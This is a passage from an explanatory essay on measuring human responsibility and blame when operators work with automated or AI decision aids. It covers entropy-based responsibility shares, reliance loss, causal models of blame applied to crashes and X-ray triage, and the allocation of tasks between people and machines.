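As predicted, students left more of the decision to the strong machine than to the weak one, and those who could see well kept more of it. The big discrepancy is in the second row, where weak inspectors with a strong machine had nearly four times the predicted share.

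They had set their thresholds too close together, an average of 2.0 apart when the ideal was 3.9. This is enough to explain the result, because thresholds one unit either side of the midpoint give a share of 47%. An inspector with those thresholds overrules the machine on about ten items in 100, but would be justified in doing so on fewer than two.

This hurt their performance. Together, the weak inspector and the strong machine achieved an effective d′ of 2.0, below the machine's own 2.3. The students would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light.

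Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability. The students did notice that the machine was good. On a seven-point scale, students rated the strong machine's ability at 5.4 and the weak one's at 3.9, whatever their own ability. But the weak inspectors rated themselves at 4.5, not far below the 5.3 that strong inspectors gave themselves.

Limited experience may have contributed. The model assumes that the inspector knows a red light is right 82% of the time, whereas the students heard only that the two machines might differ in accuracy. In 50 practice trials with the strong machine, a student would have seen about 21 red lights, of which about four were wrong, and that is not much evidence for disregarding their own judgment almost completely. People may also think of the work as teamwork and want to do their part. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback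 on the Use of Decision Automation* suggests this explanation for operators who follow some of an aid's advice but also try to contribute themselves, usually with worse results than they could have achieved.

### A machine with different priorities

A second experiment tested a less obvious prediction. Thirty students, all with a d′ of 1, worked with two machines that both had a d′ of 2.3. One had the same threshold as before. The other had an extremely low threshold, so it showed a red light for 99.6% of the defective items but also for 65% of the intact ones.

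About 80% of all items therefore got a red light, and only 51% of those were defective. That is only slightly above the 40% that the inspector would have assumed without the light, so she has to rely on her own judgement in most cases. The model predicted a share of 73% with this machine, and Douer and Meyer measured 85%. With the ordinary machine, the model again predicted 12%, and they measured 43%, close to the first experiment's 46%.

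The students rated the over-cautious machine's ability at 3.6 and the other's at 5.9, although the two were equally sensitive. The over-cautious machine's green lights were right 99% of the time, so the students should have accepted almost every green item. Their average threshold after a green light, 0.6 above the midpoint, implies that they rejected about one in seven. A designer who sets an alarm to catch nearly everything may leave operators with a larger share in the decisions and lead them to distrust the machine even when it is reliable.

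Across the six combinations in the two experiments, the average measured share had a correlation of 0.98 with the predicted share. The model therefore ranks the situations well, but its percentages aren't necessarily right. The predictions ranged from 12% to 87%, while the measured shares ranged only from 43% to 85%. For people like these participants, the model will probably underestimate how much influence operators have when the machine is better than they are. A few hours on a real production line might widen or narrow that gap.

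The students' sense of their contribution also followed the measured shares closely, though it depended more on how good the machine seemed than on how much they had actually contributed. Once Douer and Meyer had put the answers on a common scale, the students' ratings of another person's responsibility were similar to their ratings of their own.

### The dairy control room

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. The factory had thirty large milk tanks, each with a sensor that alerted the control room when the tank was empty. The operator then pressed a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the sensors short-circuited and reported that a tank was empty when it still contained milk. If the operator pressed the button, the detergent ruined the milk.

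Each tank emptied about 4.8 times a day, so the control room received about 144 genuine alerts a day. It received only one false alert a month, so 99.975% of alerts were correct. Operators could also remember roughly when they had last filled a tank, and estimated that they were right about its contents nine times in ten.

Suppose an alert sounds and the operator thinks the tank still has milk in it. The alert is so reliable that there is still a 99.8% chance the tank is empty. Flushing a tank with milk in it costs about 5,040 shekels, so the expected cost of pressing the button is about 11 shekels. Checking means leaving the control room, climbing a ladder and opening the lid. If the tank is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels, so the expected cost of checking is about 748. An operator who wants to minimise losses should therefore always press the button, even when in doubt. The alert then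 completely determines the action, and the operator's computed share is zero.

Five people at the factory read descriptions of incidents and rated the operator's responsibility from 0 to 100%. In the first incident, the operator flushed a tank during a busy morning and destroyed 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. A control-room operator rated the responsibility as low, while the shift supervisor rated it as full. The chief financial officer, the quality assurance manager and a production-line worker gave ratings similar to the supervisor's. In the second incident, the loss was 2,000 shekels and the tank had been full some hours before, which made the alert more plausible. The supervisor, the financial officer and the quality assurance manager assigned the operator only part of the responsibility, but the production-line worker still assigned all of it.

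In the third incident, the operator suspected a false alert, went to check and found the tank empty, which cost 750 shekels. Most of the raters approved of the decision to check, but the supervisor, the financial officer and the production worker still considered the operator responsible for the delay. These three held the operator responsible when money was lost, whether the operator had obeyed the alert or questioned it.

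Five raters are too few to show how managers in general think, and Douer and colleagues call the ratings anecdotal. The supervisor's view of the first incident also has some merit. He had filled that tank himself about half an hour earlier, and a full tank usually lasts four hours. He was out of the room when the alert came, and he said that the operator could have called him.

The calculation leaves out this option because it lets the operator only flush the tank or inspect it. On the factory's figures, inspection is worthwhile once the chance that the tank still has milk exceeds 13%. To reach that threshold, the operator would need evidence that is about 600 times more likely if the tank is full than if it is empty. A memory that is right nine times in ten is far too weak, but a colleague's report that he filled the tank half an hour ago might be enough. Phoning someone about each of the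 144 daily alerts would not be worthwhile, since pressing the button loses an average of little more than one shekel per alert. But if the operator had some reason to think this tank was recently full, a quick call could have been reasonable.

A share of zero therefore describes the best policy for a typical alert, given a particular list of options. It does not determine what the operator should have done on a given occasion. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose separate measures for a single past event, including one for how reasonable the chosen action was.

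### Why a share is neither merit nor blame

A high share can result from using the machine badly. The weak inspectors in the experiments had a share of 46% instead of 12% for this reason. The table compares six ways an inspector with a d′ of 1 could work with the strong machine. The shares and scores follow from the payoffs and probabilities in Douer and Meyer's task.

| What the inspector does | Departures from the machine per 100 items | Share | Points per 100 items |
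|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys the light | 0 | 0% | 70 |
| Uses the ideal thresholds | 1.6 | 12% | 71 |
| Uses thresholds one unit either side of the midpoint | 10 | 47% | 65 |
| Reverses the machine's classification at random, one time in ten | 10 | 47% | 52 |
| Ignores the light and judges by length | 36 | 94% | 26 |
| Reverses the machine's classification every time | 100 | 0% | −110 |

The random inspector adds only errors, yet she has the same share as someone who uses her eyes but trusts them too much. Entropy measures how unpredictable the verdicts are once the light is known, and mistakes make them unpredictable just as good judgement does. If a regulator required a minimum share as evidence of meaningful oversight, a company could meet it by hiring careless inspectors.

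In the last row, a saboteur rejects every green item and accepts every red one. She determines the result completely and makes it as bad as possible, but her share is zero because knowing the light leaves no uncertainty about what she will do. A low share therefore cannot excuse an operator unless we also know that she was following good advice and not defying it.

The inspector who ignores the light has a share of 94%, not 100%, because her verdicts are still correlated with the machine's. Both depend on whether the item is defective. If she never made a mistake and never looked at a machine that was also never wrong, their verdicts would always match and her share would be zero, even though she did all the work herself. Douer and Meyer describe the share as the person's *unique* contribution, and in that sense zero is correct, since the outcome would have been the same without her. It is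 still a poor description of her effort or skill.

One could equally measure how much of the outcome the person's information explains. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) does this for text written with a language model, dividing the information that the output shares with the human's input by the total information in the output. By this measure, the perfect inspector's contribution would be 100%, because her knowledge of the item fully determines the verdict. Both approaches are consistent, and they differ only in who gets credit for the information that person and machine share. Anyone who reports such a percentage should say which approach they used.

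The formula also leaves out the stakes. Suppose a machine recommends "continue" and "stop" equally often, and its operator departs from its advice once in 10,000 decisions. Her share is about 0.15%, whether that one intervention saves a few minutes or prevents an explosion. The formula divides influence only between the person and the automation, so it also leaves out the manager who bought the machine or a second operator on the same shift. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) proposes a measure that treats all agents equally, human or automated, but it applies to agents moving through a shared space, such as cars and pedestrians.

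The entropy measure is more useful for comparing designs before anything goes wrong. If a hospital is told that doctors will "make the final decision", but a calculation with realistic accuracies gives them a share of 5%, the hospital should not expect the doctors to catch many of the software's errors.

### Measuring what misused advice costs

It makes more sense to judge an operator's use of advice by what her choices gain or lose than by whether the advice she followed was right. Many researchers have defined appropriate reliance as accepting a machine's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that any benchmark for an operator, including this one, has to allow for the limited information she had when she decided. An inspector who follows a red light that is right 82% of the time will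 sometimes reject an intact item, and this does not make her over-reliant.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, replace that definition with a comparison of payoffs. The person first gives her own answer, then sees the machine's and chooses between the two. Her reliance is the proportion of disagreements in which she goes with the machine. Guo and colleagues compare her score with a baseline, which is the higher of the scores from always using her own answer and always using the machine's, and with a benchmark, which is the score of a rational decision-maker who has the same information and chooses the better answer case by case.

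In the inspection task with a weak inspector and a strong machine, the two disagree on about 36 of every 100 items. The baseline is 70 points, the score from always using the machine's answer, and the benchmark is about 71. A rational inspector would accept the machine's answer in about 96% of the disagreements.

Suppose the inspector follows the machine in only 73% of these cases. If she overrules it where her own evidence is strongest, she scores about 65 points. Guo and colleagues call the drop from 71 to 65 *reliance loss*, because it comes from overruling the machine too often. If she instead chooses at random which cases to overrule, she scores about 58. The further drop from 65 to 58 is *discrimination loss*, which comes from overruling the machine in the wrong cases. An employer could reduce reliance loss by telling her how accurate the machine is overall. To reduce discrimination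 loss, she needs help recognising when the machine is likely to fail.

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is the most that person and machine could gain by working together. This makes different experiments comparable, but it can mislead when the gap is tiny. Here the gap is only 0.7 points, so both losses are several times the possible gain. The gap is still useful to know because it shows that even perfect cooperation would hardly improve on the machine, and the employer might do better to give the inspector other work.

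Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. They found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' answers. The experiment was therefore badly suited to finding out whether people and AI together can outperform either alone.

In another experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Together they did better than either did alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. The original researchers suspected that the AI's explanations had led people to rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants had relied on it too much, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came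 from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions, so a general warning to be more sceptical would not have addressed the main problem.

The benchmark is harder to calculate for real work than for judgments about rectangles. If every review or question in the data is different, each provides only one outcome for estimating the chance that the AI is right about it. A calculation that uses these single outcomes as its estimates gives the rational decision-maker almost perfect knowledge and makes real people look worse than they are. Guo and colleagues used this benchmark for their main results, then checked their conclusions with a stricter one that groups similar cases together. An employer would also have to record each operator's own answer before showing her the machine's, which takes time and may change how she works.

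### Overlapping evidence and changing ability

Later research examines some of the assumptions behind the ideal operator. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures the value of information that either a person or an AI system has and the other has not used. Before anyone asks an operator to review more decisions, this measurement helps identify where she could contribute.

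*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers what happens when the person's evidence and the AI's overlap. A perfectly rational user never does worse with AI advice than without it, since she can always ignore it. But the benefit shrinks if the AI mostly repeats what she already knows, and it is smaller for experts than for beginners. If real users do worse with the AI, the cause must be how they use it, for example by treating overlapping evidence as independent. An inspector who sees a dark mark and then a red light may feel doubly sure of a defect, though the machine's camera may have reacted to the same harmless shadow. She would then give the light too much weight, unlike the students in Tel Aviv, who gave it too little.

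Ability can also change during a shift. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) extends the analysis to decisions in which conditions change over time. Saad and Meyer find that a machine strongly influences people only if it is highly sensitive, and even then it is unlikely to sway someone who is also highly sensitive. Near the levels of ability at which the machine's influence becomes strong, a modest loss of sensitivity through fatigue can sharply reduce the person's share, which they call a "Responsibility Cliff". In the simpler model, if fatigue lowers the d′ of an inspector working with the strong machine from 2.3 in the morning to 1 in the evening, her ideal share falls from 47% to 12%. A company that tested her influence only in the morning would greatly overestimate her influence in the evening.

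## Assigning blame for a single event

The entropy share is an average over many decisions. To judge a single crash, an investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the driver, the machine or both had acted differently. Structural causal models make this comparison explicit, and several formulas for responsibility and blame use them.

### Two crashes

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that state how each variable depends on the others. Suppose a car with automatic braking approaches a broken-down lorry. The driver should be watching the road but is reading a message, and a dirty sensor keeps the braking system from reacting. Let *D* be 1 if the driver acts and 0 if she does not, let *M* be 1 if the braking system acts and 0 if it does not, and let *C* be 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not.

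On a dry road, either the driver or the machine could stop the car alone. Call this the backup case. Its equation is

*C* = (1 − *D*) × (1 − *M*).

On an icy road, braking is not enough. The machine has to slow the car while the driver steers round the lorry, and the car crashes unless both do their part. In this joint case,

*C* = 1 − *D* × *M*.

In both cases *D* and *M* are 0, so *C* is 1.

To find out what would have happened if the driver had acted, the investigator sets *D* to 1, leaves the other equations alone and recalculates. In the backup case *C* becomes 0, so the driver could have prevented the crash, and the same test gives the same result for the machine. The result is reliable only if the other equations are right. If pressing the pedal switched off the automatic braking, for example, the equation for *M* would have to include *D*.

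In the joint case, correcting only the driver's failure (setting *D* to 1) would not prevent the crash (*C* stays at 1), because the machine still fails to brake. Correcting only the machine's failure (*M*) would not prevent it either. A test that changes one variable at a time would imply that neither failure caused the crash. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl avoid this result by letting the investigator change other variables too, within limits. The driver's failure counts as a cause because the crash would have depended on it if the machine had braked properly.

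### The degree of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) quantifies this idea. An action that did not cause the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0. Otherwise the degree is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the action decisive. In the backup case *k* is 0, so the driver and the machine each score 1. In the joint case each party's action is decisive only if the other party's failure is repaired, so *k* is 1 and each scores 1/2.

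In their election example, if a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result and scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6.

The scores add up to 2 in the backup case and 11/6 in the unanimous election, so they are not shares of a fixed amount. Two lifeguards who both ignore a drowning swimmer can each be fully responsible, because each could have saved the swimmer alone. If the investigator forced the scores to sum to 1, the driver would get 1/2 in both crashes, which would hide the fact that she could have prevented the dry-road crash without help.

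The measure also has the awkward consequence of lowering the driver's score when the machine fails too. On the icy road, she scores 1 if the machine brakes properly and only she fails, but 1/2 if both fail, although she behaved no better. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law often rejects this kind of reduction, since one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

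The score depends on how much detail the model contains. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. In a model with only two throws and a broken bottle, the children are interchangeable and each scores 1/2. Once the model includes whose rock hit, only Suzy's throw is a cause. Her score is then 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the investigator may imagine that Billy, who never misses, throws and misses. Similarly, if an accident report records that both the driver and the automation steered towards a barrier, but not whose steering took effect first, an investigator may count an action that had no effect as a cause.

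Counting changes also ignores their size, so Chockler and Halpern propose weights. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch, which can hold 999, collapses. They give each person a score of 1/2 and want the first to bear more responsibility. By their own definition, though, both score 1, with or without weights, because removing either load would have saved the porch. The weights matter only if the porch cannot hold even 100 pounds, in which case the scores are 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1/2 each.

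### Blame and beliefs

An investigator calculates the degree of responsibility from known facts, but the driver had to act without knowing whether the machine would brake. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility she should have expected, given a stated set of beliefs. To calculate it, the investigator lists the situations that were possible before the driver acted, multiplies the probability of each by her degree of responsibility in it, and adds the results.

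Suppose that in the backup case the operator was 95% sure the machine would brake. Her responsibility is 0 if it brakes, because there is no crash, and 1 if it does not. Her degree of blame is therefore 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. If proper training would have taught her to be only 60% confident, her blame under that belief is 0.4.

In the joint case, trusting the machine increases the driver's blame for failing to steer rather than reducing it. If she thinks the machine will brake, she should also think that the outcome depends on her steering. If she is 95% confident that it will brake, her blame is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.975.

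| Confidence that the machine will brake | Blame in the backup case | Blame in the joint case |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.975 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.80 |

A driver's statement that she trusted the automation is therefore an excuse only if the automation could have done the job without her.

The formula works with any set of beliefs, so someone has to choose one. The driver's actual beliefs are a poor choice by themselves, because a driver who never opened the manual and trusts the machine completely would have no blame in the backup case. Her actual beliefs still matter for judging intent. If she was 90% sure the machine would fail and kept reading anyway, her blame is 0.9, and a figure based on her training would understate it.

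Judging the driver by the beliefs her role required is fairer if she had the training or chose to miss it. If her employer never offered any, 0.4 is the blame she would have had if it had trained her. A reasonable untrained person who had seen the machine brake correctly 19 times out of 20 might well be about 95% confident that it would do so again. On that basis the driver's blame is low, and the investigator should look at whoever had the better figures and kept them from her. Choosing between these beliefs requires a standard of reasonable action, which the formula does not contain.

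Using what people learned afterwards would be worse, because it builds hindsight bias into the calculation. Once everyone knows that the machine failed, the driver's blame in the backup case rises to 1. Later information is more useful for compensation. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, which raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs $300, so the expected extra cost beforehand is $30. Once the neighbour has caught a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that he would have avoided it without the spraying, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

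### The cost of a better action

The degree of blame does not take into account how hard it would have been to do better. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare the action a person took with each alternative she had. They start with the reduction in the probability of harm that the alternative would have brought, then discount it for cost:

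blameworthiness = reduction in probability × (*N* − extra cost) / *N*.

The number *N* must be larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less costs matter. The person's overall score is the highest of the scores calculated for each alternative. In the paper's example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction made Tom's death certain, but the cost of the alternative was so high that Bob's blameworthiness can be close to zero.

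Suppose the driver on the dry road should have been 60% confident that the machine would brake, so continuing to read carried a 40% chance of a crash. Braking gently would have reduced this to 10% with no downside. Braking hard would have reduced it to zero, but with a risk from the car behind that we value at 20 units. If *N* is 100, gentle braking gives 0.30 and hard braking gives 0.4 × 80/100, or 0.32, so her score is 0.32. If *N* is 50, hard braking gives only 0.24 and her score is 0.30. Investigators who agree on every fact can still disagree about *N*, and the formula does not help them settle it.

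The comparison makes blameworthiness depend directly on the operator's capacity. If about a third of drivers given four seconds' warning would have avoided the lorry on the motorway, a driver who ignored that warning in a car without automatic braking would have a blameworthiness of about 1/3 for the collision. With twelve seconds' warning, it would be close to 1.

An alternative action counts toward blame only if it would have made the particular outcome less likely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who fails to pull a lever, and six people die. Pulling it would not have helped five of them but would probably have saved the sixth, so the person is blameworthy only for the sixth death.

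The blameworthiness score depends entirely on what the person should have expected beforehand. A driver who reads while an automated system handles the braking is equally blameworthy whether the system brakes perfectly or fails. She is also just as blameworthy if her own brakes are broken and she doesn't know it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore treat blameworthiness as one part of moral responsibility, alongside causation and intention.

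The formula leaves out how bad the harm is. A 5% chance of a crash gives a score of 0.05 whether the likely result is a dented bumper or a death. A driver who risked someone's life to finish a message was reckless, but a score of 0.05 makes the blame look trivial.

### Sorting the errors of a person and an AI system

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, apply similar ideas to organisations that let an AI system decide some cases alone. In their causal model, the system receives information about a case and gives an answer and a confidence level. If the confidence level is high, the answer becomes the decision. Otherwise, the system flags the case, and a person decides after considering the information and the system's answer.

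Qi and colleagues' first calculation compares this arrangement with one in which a person decides everything. The blameworthiness of introducing the AI is the resulting increase in the probability of a wrong decision, multiplied by a discount for the time or money saved. It therefore measures the organisation's choice, not how well the person on duty performed. Qi and colleagues don't specify how to set the discount, and they don't report one in either of their case studies.

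They then assign responsibility for individual errors. An error is "avoidable" if a person working alone would have got the case right, and "inevitable" if that person would have made the same mistake. They tested this on 5,863 chest X-rays, some showing pneumonia, using a simple neural network as the AI system and a stronger one, ResNet-18, in place of the doctor.

| Type of error | Number | Responsible party |
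|---|---|---|
| Inevitable, flagged | 2 | The person |
| Inevitable, not flagged | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |

The person is responsible for two of the 158 errors, and the AI and the designers are responsible for the other 156. Yet 85 of the errors would have occurred even if the "doctor" had examined every image. Qi and colleagues accept that flagging the 83 inevitable cases would have made no difference. They assign responsibility based on what a responsible AI system should be expected to know, and they think it should always consider that asking a person might help. That is a sensible rule for designers, but it departs from the counterfactual reasoning in the rest of the framework.

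The rule for flagged errors is harder to defend. It holds the person responsible for exactly the mistakes they would also have made alone. If a shadow on an X-ray is too faint for any competent doctor to see, the doctor who receives the flagged image is blamed for missing it, though a test of capacity would excuse them. The framework also gives a questionable result when a doctor who would have been right alone follows the AI's tentative wrong answer. This error counts as avoidable, so the framework assigns responsibility to the AI and the designers of the flagging, even though the AI flagged the case.

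The framework defines blameworthiness as a difference between two probabilities of error, but neither case study measures it that way. In the X-ray study, Qi and colleagues use the fall in the F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, from 0.896 to 0.831. In the other study, GPT-4 replaced one of two human graders of school essays. The combined grades had an agreement score of 0.478 with the correct ones, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Qi and colleagues report a blameworthiness of 1 − 0.478, or 0.522. This calculation includes no measured result for human graders working without AI. No doctor took part in the X-ray study, so its results cannot show how responsibility would be divided in a hospital.

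### Having had a way to prevent it

Some researchers replace degrees of responsibility with a yes-or-no test. A person is strategically responsible for an outcome if, at some point, she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, illustrate this with American nuclear missiles. The president must authorise a launch, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented the launch.

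Suppose the country is under attack, the president authorises a launch and one officer refuses to turn his key. Nobody is strategically responsible for the failure to launch, since no individual could have guaranteed that both keys would turn. This holds even if the other officer turned his key, so that the refusal alone prevented the launch. In that case, Chockler and Halpern's measure would give the officer who refused a score of 1.

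Under the strategic test, the driver and the machine are both responsible for the crash in the backup case, because each could have prevented the harm. Neither is responsible in the joint case, because neither could have prevented it alone. This leaves a responsibility gap, whereas the degree of responsibility assigns each of them 1/2.

Naumov and Tao prove that when everyone knows what has already happened and there are two possible outcomes, such gaps are impossible if and only if the process is an "elected dictatorship". In an elected dictatorship, however events unfold, at some point one individual has the power to guarantee either outcome. A driver with twelve seconds' warning and working brakes has that power. So does a dean who can either decide a matter herself or pass it to a three-member committee that votes by secret ballot. If the committee makes a bad decision, no member could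 have prevented it alone, but the dean could have.

The result changes when people lack information. Suppose an operator has two unlabelled levers, one of which stops a press. She could prevent an injury by pulling the right lever, but she does not know which one it is. Naumov and Tao therefore require that a responsible person also knows how to prevent the outcome. Without full information, there are still no gaps if there is always someone who at some point knows how to bring about either outcome, but this condition is no longer necessary. The theorem also fails with three possible outcomes, and real accidents have many.

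The test's main weakness for judging operators is that it holds people responsible only if they had a certain way to avoid the outcome. A driver who would have avoided the lorry 99 times out of 100 had no certain way to do so, so under the test she is no more responsible than a passenger asleep in the back. Blameworthiness is a much better measure for her case because it depends on how far she could have reduced the risk.

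Strategic responsibility can also fall on several people at once. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) calls this diffusion and considers it generally undesirable. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Naumov and Tao show that two agents can avoid it only if one of them makes the decision alone. This would often make people less safe. If a machine misses one hazard in 20 and a driver independently misses one in 10, both miss the same hazard only once in 200. Removing either of them would make it clear who was responsible but cause at least ten times as many crashes.

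### Responsibility for the gap itself

Even if nobody could have prevented a harm, somebody may have been able to prevent the gap in responsibility for it. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the organiser assigned a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible, but if not, the organiser has "second-order" responsibility for the fact that no one is accountable.

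Suppose a carmaker can choose a four-second or a twelve-second warning, and four seconds is too short for any driver to react. With the shorter warning, nobody can prevent the crash once the car has signalled. Choosing twelve seconds would not have guaranteed safety, since the driver might have kept reading, but it would have guaranteed that if a crash happened, someone could have prevented it. By choosing four seconds, the company becomes second-order responsible. If it could also have made the car brake automatically, it could have prevented the crash itself and is responsible in the ordinary sense.

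Jiang and Naumov study processes in which agents act one after another, each knowing the earlier choices. They prove that with *n* agents, at least one is always responsible at some order up to *n*, as long as some combination of actions would have avoided the harm. With two agents, such as a carmaker and a driver, this means someone is responsible at the second order or lower.

This does not remove the responsibility gap that Matthias described. The theorem's agents can include machines, so the one it identifies may be software that nobody can meaningfully blame. The ordering can also be misleading. Suppose two factories on a river each have enough waste to kill all the fish, and the second decides whether to dump its waste after seeing what the first has done. If only the first dumps its waste, it killed the fish by itself. Yet it has only second-order responsibility, because the second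 could have killed them anyway. The gap here comes from requiring a guarantee against everything others might do, and it disappears if the investigator considers what they actually did.

### Shares that add up

Individual blame scores can be too low when many people contribute to a harm. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, consider 100 fishermen whose lake will be empty if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects many others to overfish, so he expects his own restraint to make almost no difference. Everyone's blameworthiness is near zero, although together they could have saved the fish. Friedenberg and Halpern first calculate the group's blameworthiness, reducing it according to how hard it would have been to coordinate. They then divide this blame among the members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that bases each member's share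 on the difference they make when they join the group, averaged over every possible order of joining.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, provide a small worked example. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes. The first would have had an 80% chance of stopping and the second 40%, and it would have been enough for one of them to stop. The probability of a crash is 1 if neither brakes, 0.6 if only the second brakes, 0.2 if only the first brakes, and 0.12 if both do. The shares are

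first car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

The two shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk that the cars would have slid into each other even if both had braked, and neither party is responsible for it. The same figures would apply to a machine with an 80% chance of stopping a car and a driver with a 40% chance, if neither braked. Shapley division gives the larger share to the party with the greater capacity. Qi and colleagues object to this because it tends to blame those who contribute more to a task.

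Friedenberg and Halpern explain that only the Shapley value satisfies three conditions. The shares must add up to the group's total, swapping the members' names must make no difference, and a member who contributes more to the blameworthiness of every possible group must not get a smaller share. Because of the first condition, when the brakes and steering are reliable, the method gives the driver and the machine 1/2 each in both the backup case and the joint case. It therefore does not distinguish a driver who could have prevented the crash alone from one who could not.

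A fixed total also lets each party's share shrink as the group grows. If a passenger in the backup case could have stopped the car with the handbrake, the driver, the machine and the passenger each get 1/3. The driver's share falls from 1/2 although she did nothing differently, and the passenger gets the same share as her although it was not his job to watch the road. A company could likewise reduce its own share by adding reviewers. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, all three would score 1, so the passenger's presence would not reduce the driver's score, but that measure also ignores the duties that come with each role.

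Blame may not have a fixed total. The philosopher David Cooper, whom Friedenberg and Halpern discuss, compared some group wrongs to a stew whose flavour comes from how its ingredients combine, so that no ingredient supplies a particular fraction of it. Ordinary judgements do not follow a simple rule either. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), including a developer in the story lowered people's causal ratings of the human user but not of the AI.

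Compensation is different, because the lorry driver's losses are a definite sum and he should not recover them twice. But the law does not always limit each defendant's liability to a share of that sum. Under joint and several liability, he could claim the whole amount from the manufacturer if the other driver had no money. The division of responsibility would matter only when the manufacturer tried to recover part of its payment from her.

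## Matching tasks and authority to ability

Formulas for blame apply after something has gone wrong. By then, whoever designed the work has made many of the decisions that matter, such as which tasks the machine does, which ones the operator keeps and what the operator may do when the two disagree. Engineers call this division of tasks and authority function allocation.

### What people and machines do better

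In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of American air traffic control. It looked for a general answer to the problem of "dividing responsibility between men and machines", and its best-known page compares the two:

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
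| Improvising | Storing information briefly and then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Read literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Parts of it are outdated, since machines now recognise patterns and learn from examples. The report itself included a warning that nobody could foresee what future machines would do. In 1962 Fitts called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

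A deeper objection is that moving a task to a machine changes the work that remains. Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so asking "who does what" misses its main effects. On the motorway, the car took over the steering, which is easy for most drivers. It left the woman to understand an emergency in two seconds, a much harder task that she hardly ever practised.

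*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the list, arguing that it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that machines take over the tasks they perform better. The paper adds that critics who want people and machines to work as a team don't tell engineers which functions to automate. It also shows that the 1951 report anticipated much of the criticism. The report urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines failed, warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot could lose their manual skills, and recommended giving operators active roles to keep them alert.

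This defends the report well, but the list less well. The operator is responsible for the tasks that remain, and the list doesn't show how hard those tasks become once the machine does the others.

*Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) divides work between humans and machines by uncertainty as well as by type of task. Holding an aircraft level is a practised skill, and software does it very well as long as the sensors are reliable. Choosing the right procedure takes more interpretation, and planning for an unfamiliar emergency takes more still. On Flight 1549, software helped keep the aircraft stable while the captain decided where to land. On Flight 447, the pilots had to take over just when iced-up sensors had made flying most difficult. Some of Cummings's examples of what machines cannot do are out of date, but designers still have to decide who takes over when the sensors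 fail.

### Duty, authority and ability

Designers also have to decide what each party is allowed to do. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, adopt an account by Flemisch and colleagues of how ability, authority, control and responsibility should fit together. Ability includes time and tools as well as skill, so it corresponds to an operator's capacity. Responsibility begins as a duty that someone assigns in advance. The account has two main rules, which together give

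responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

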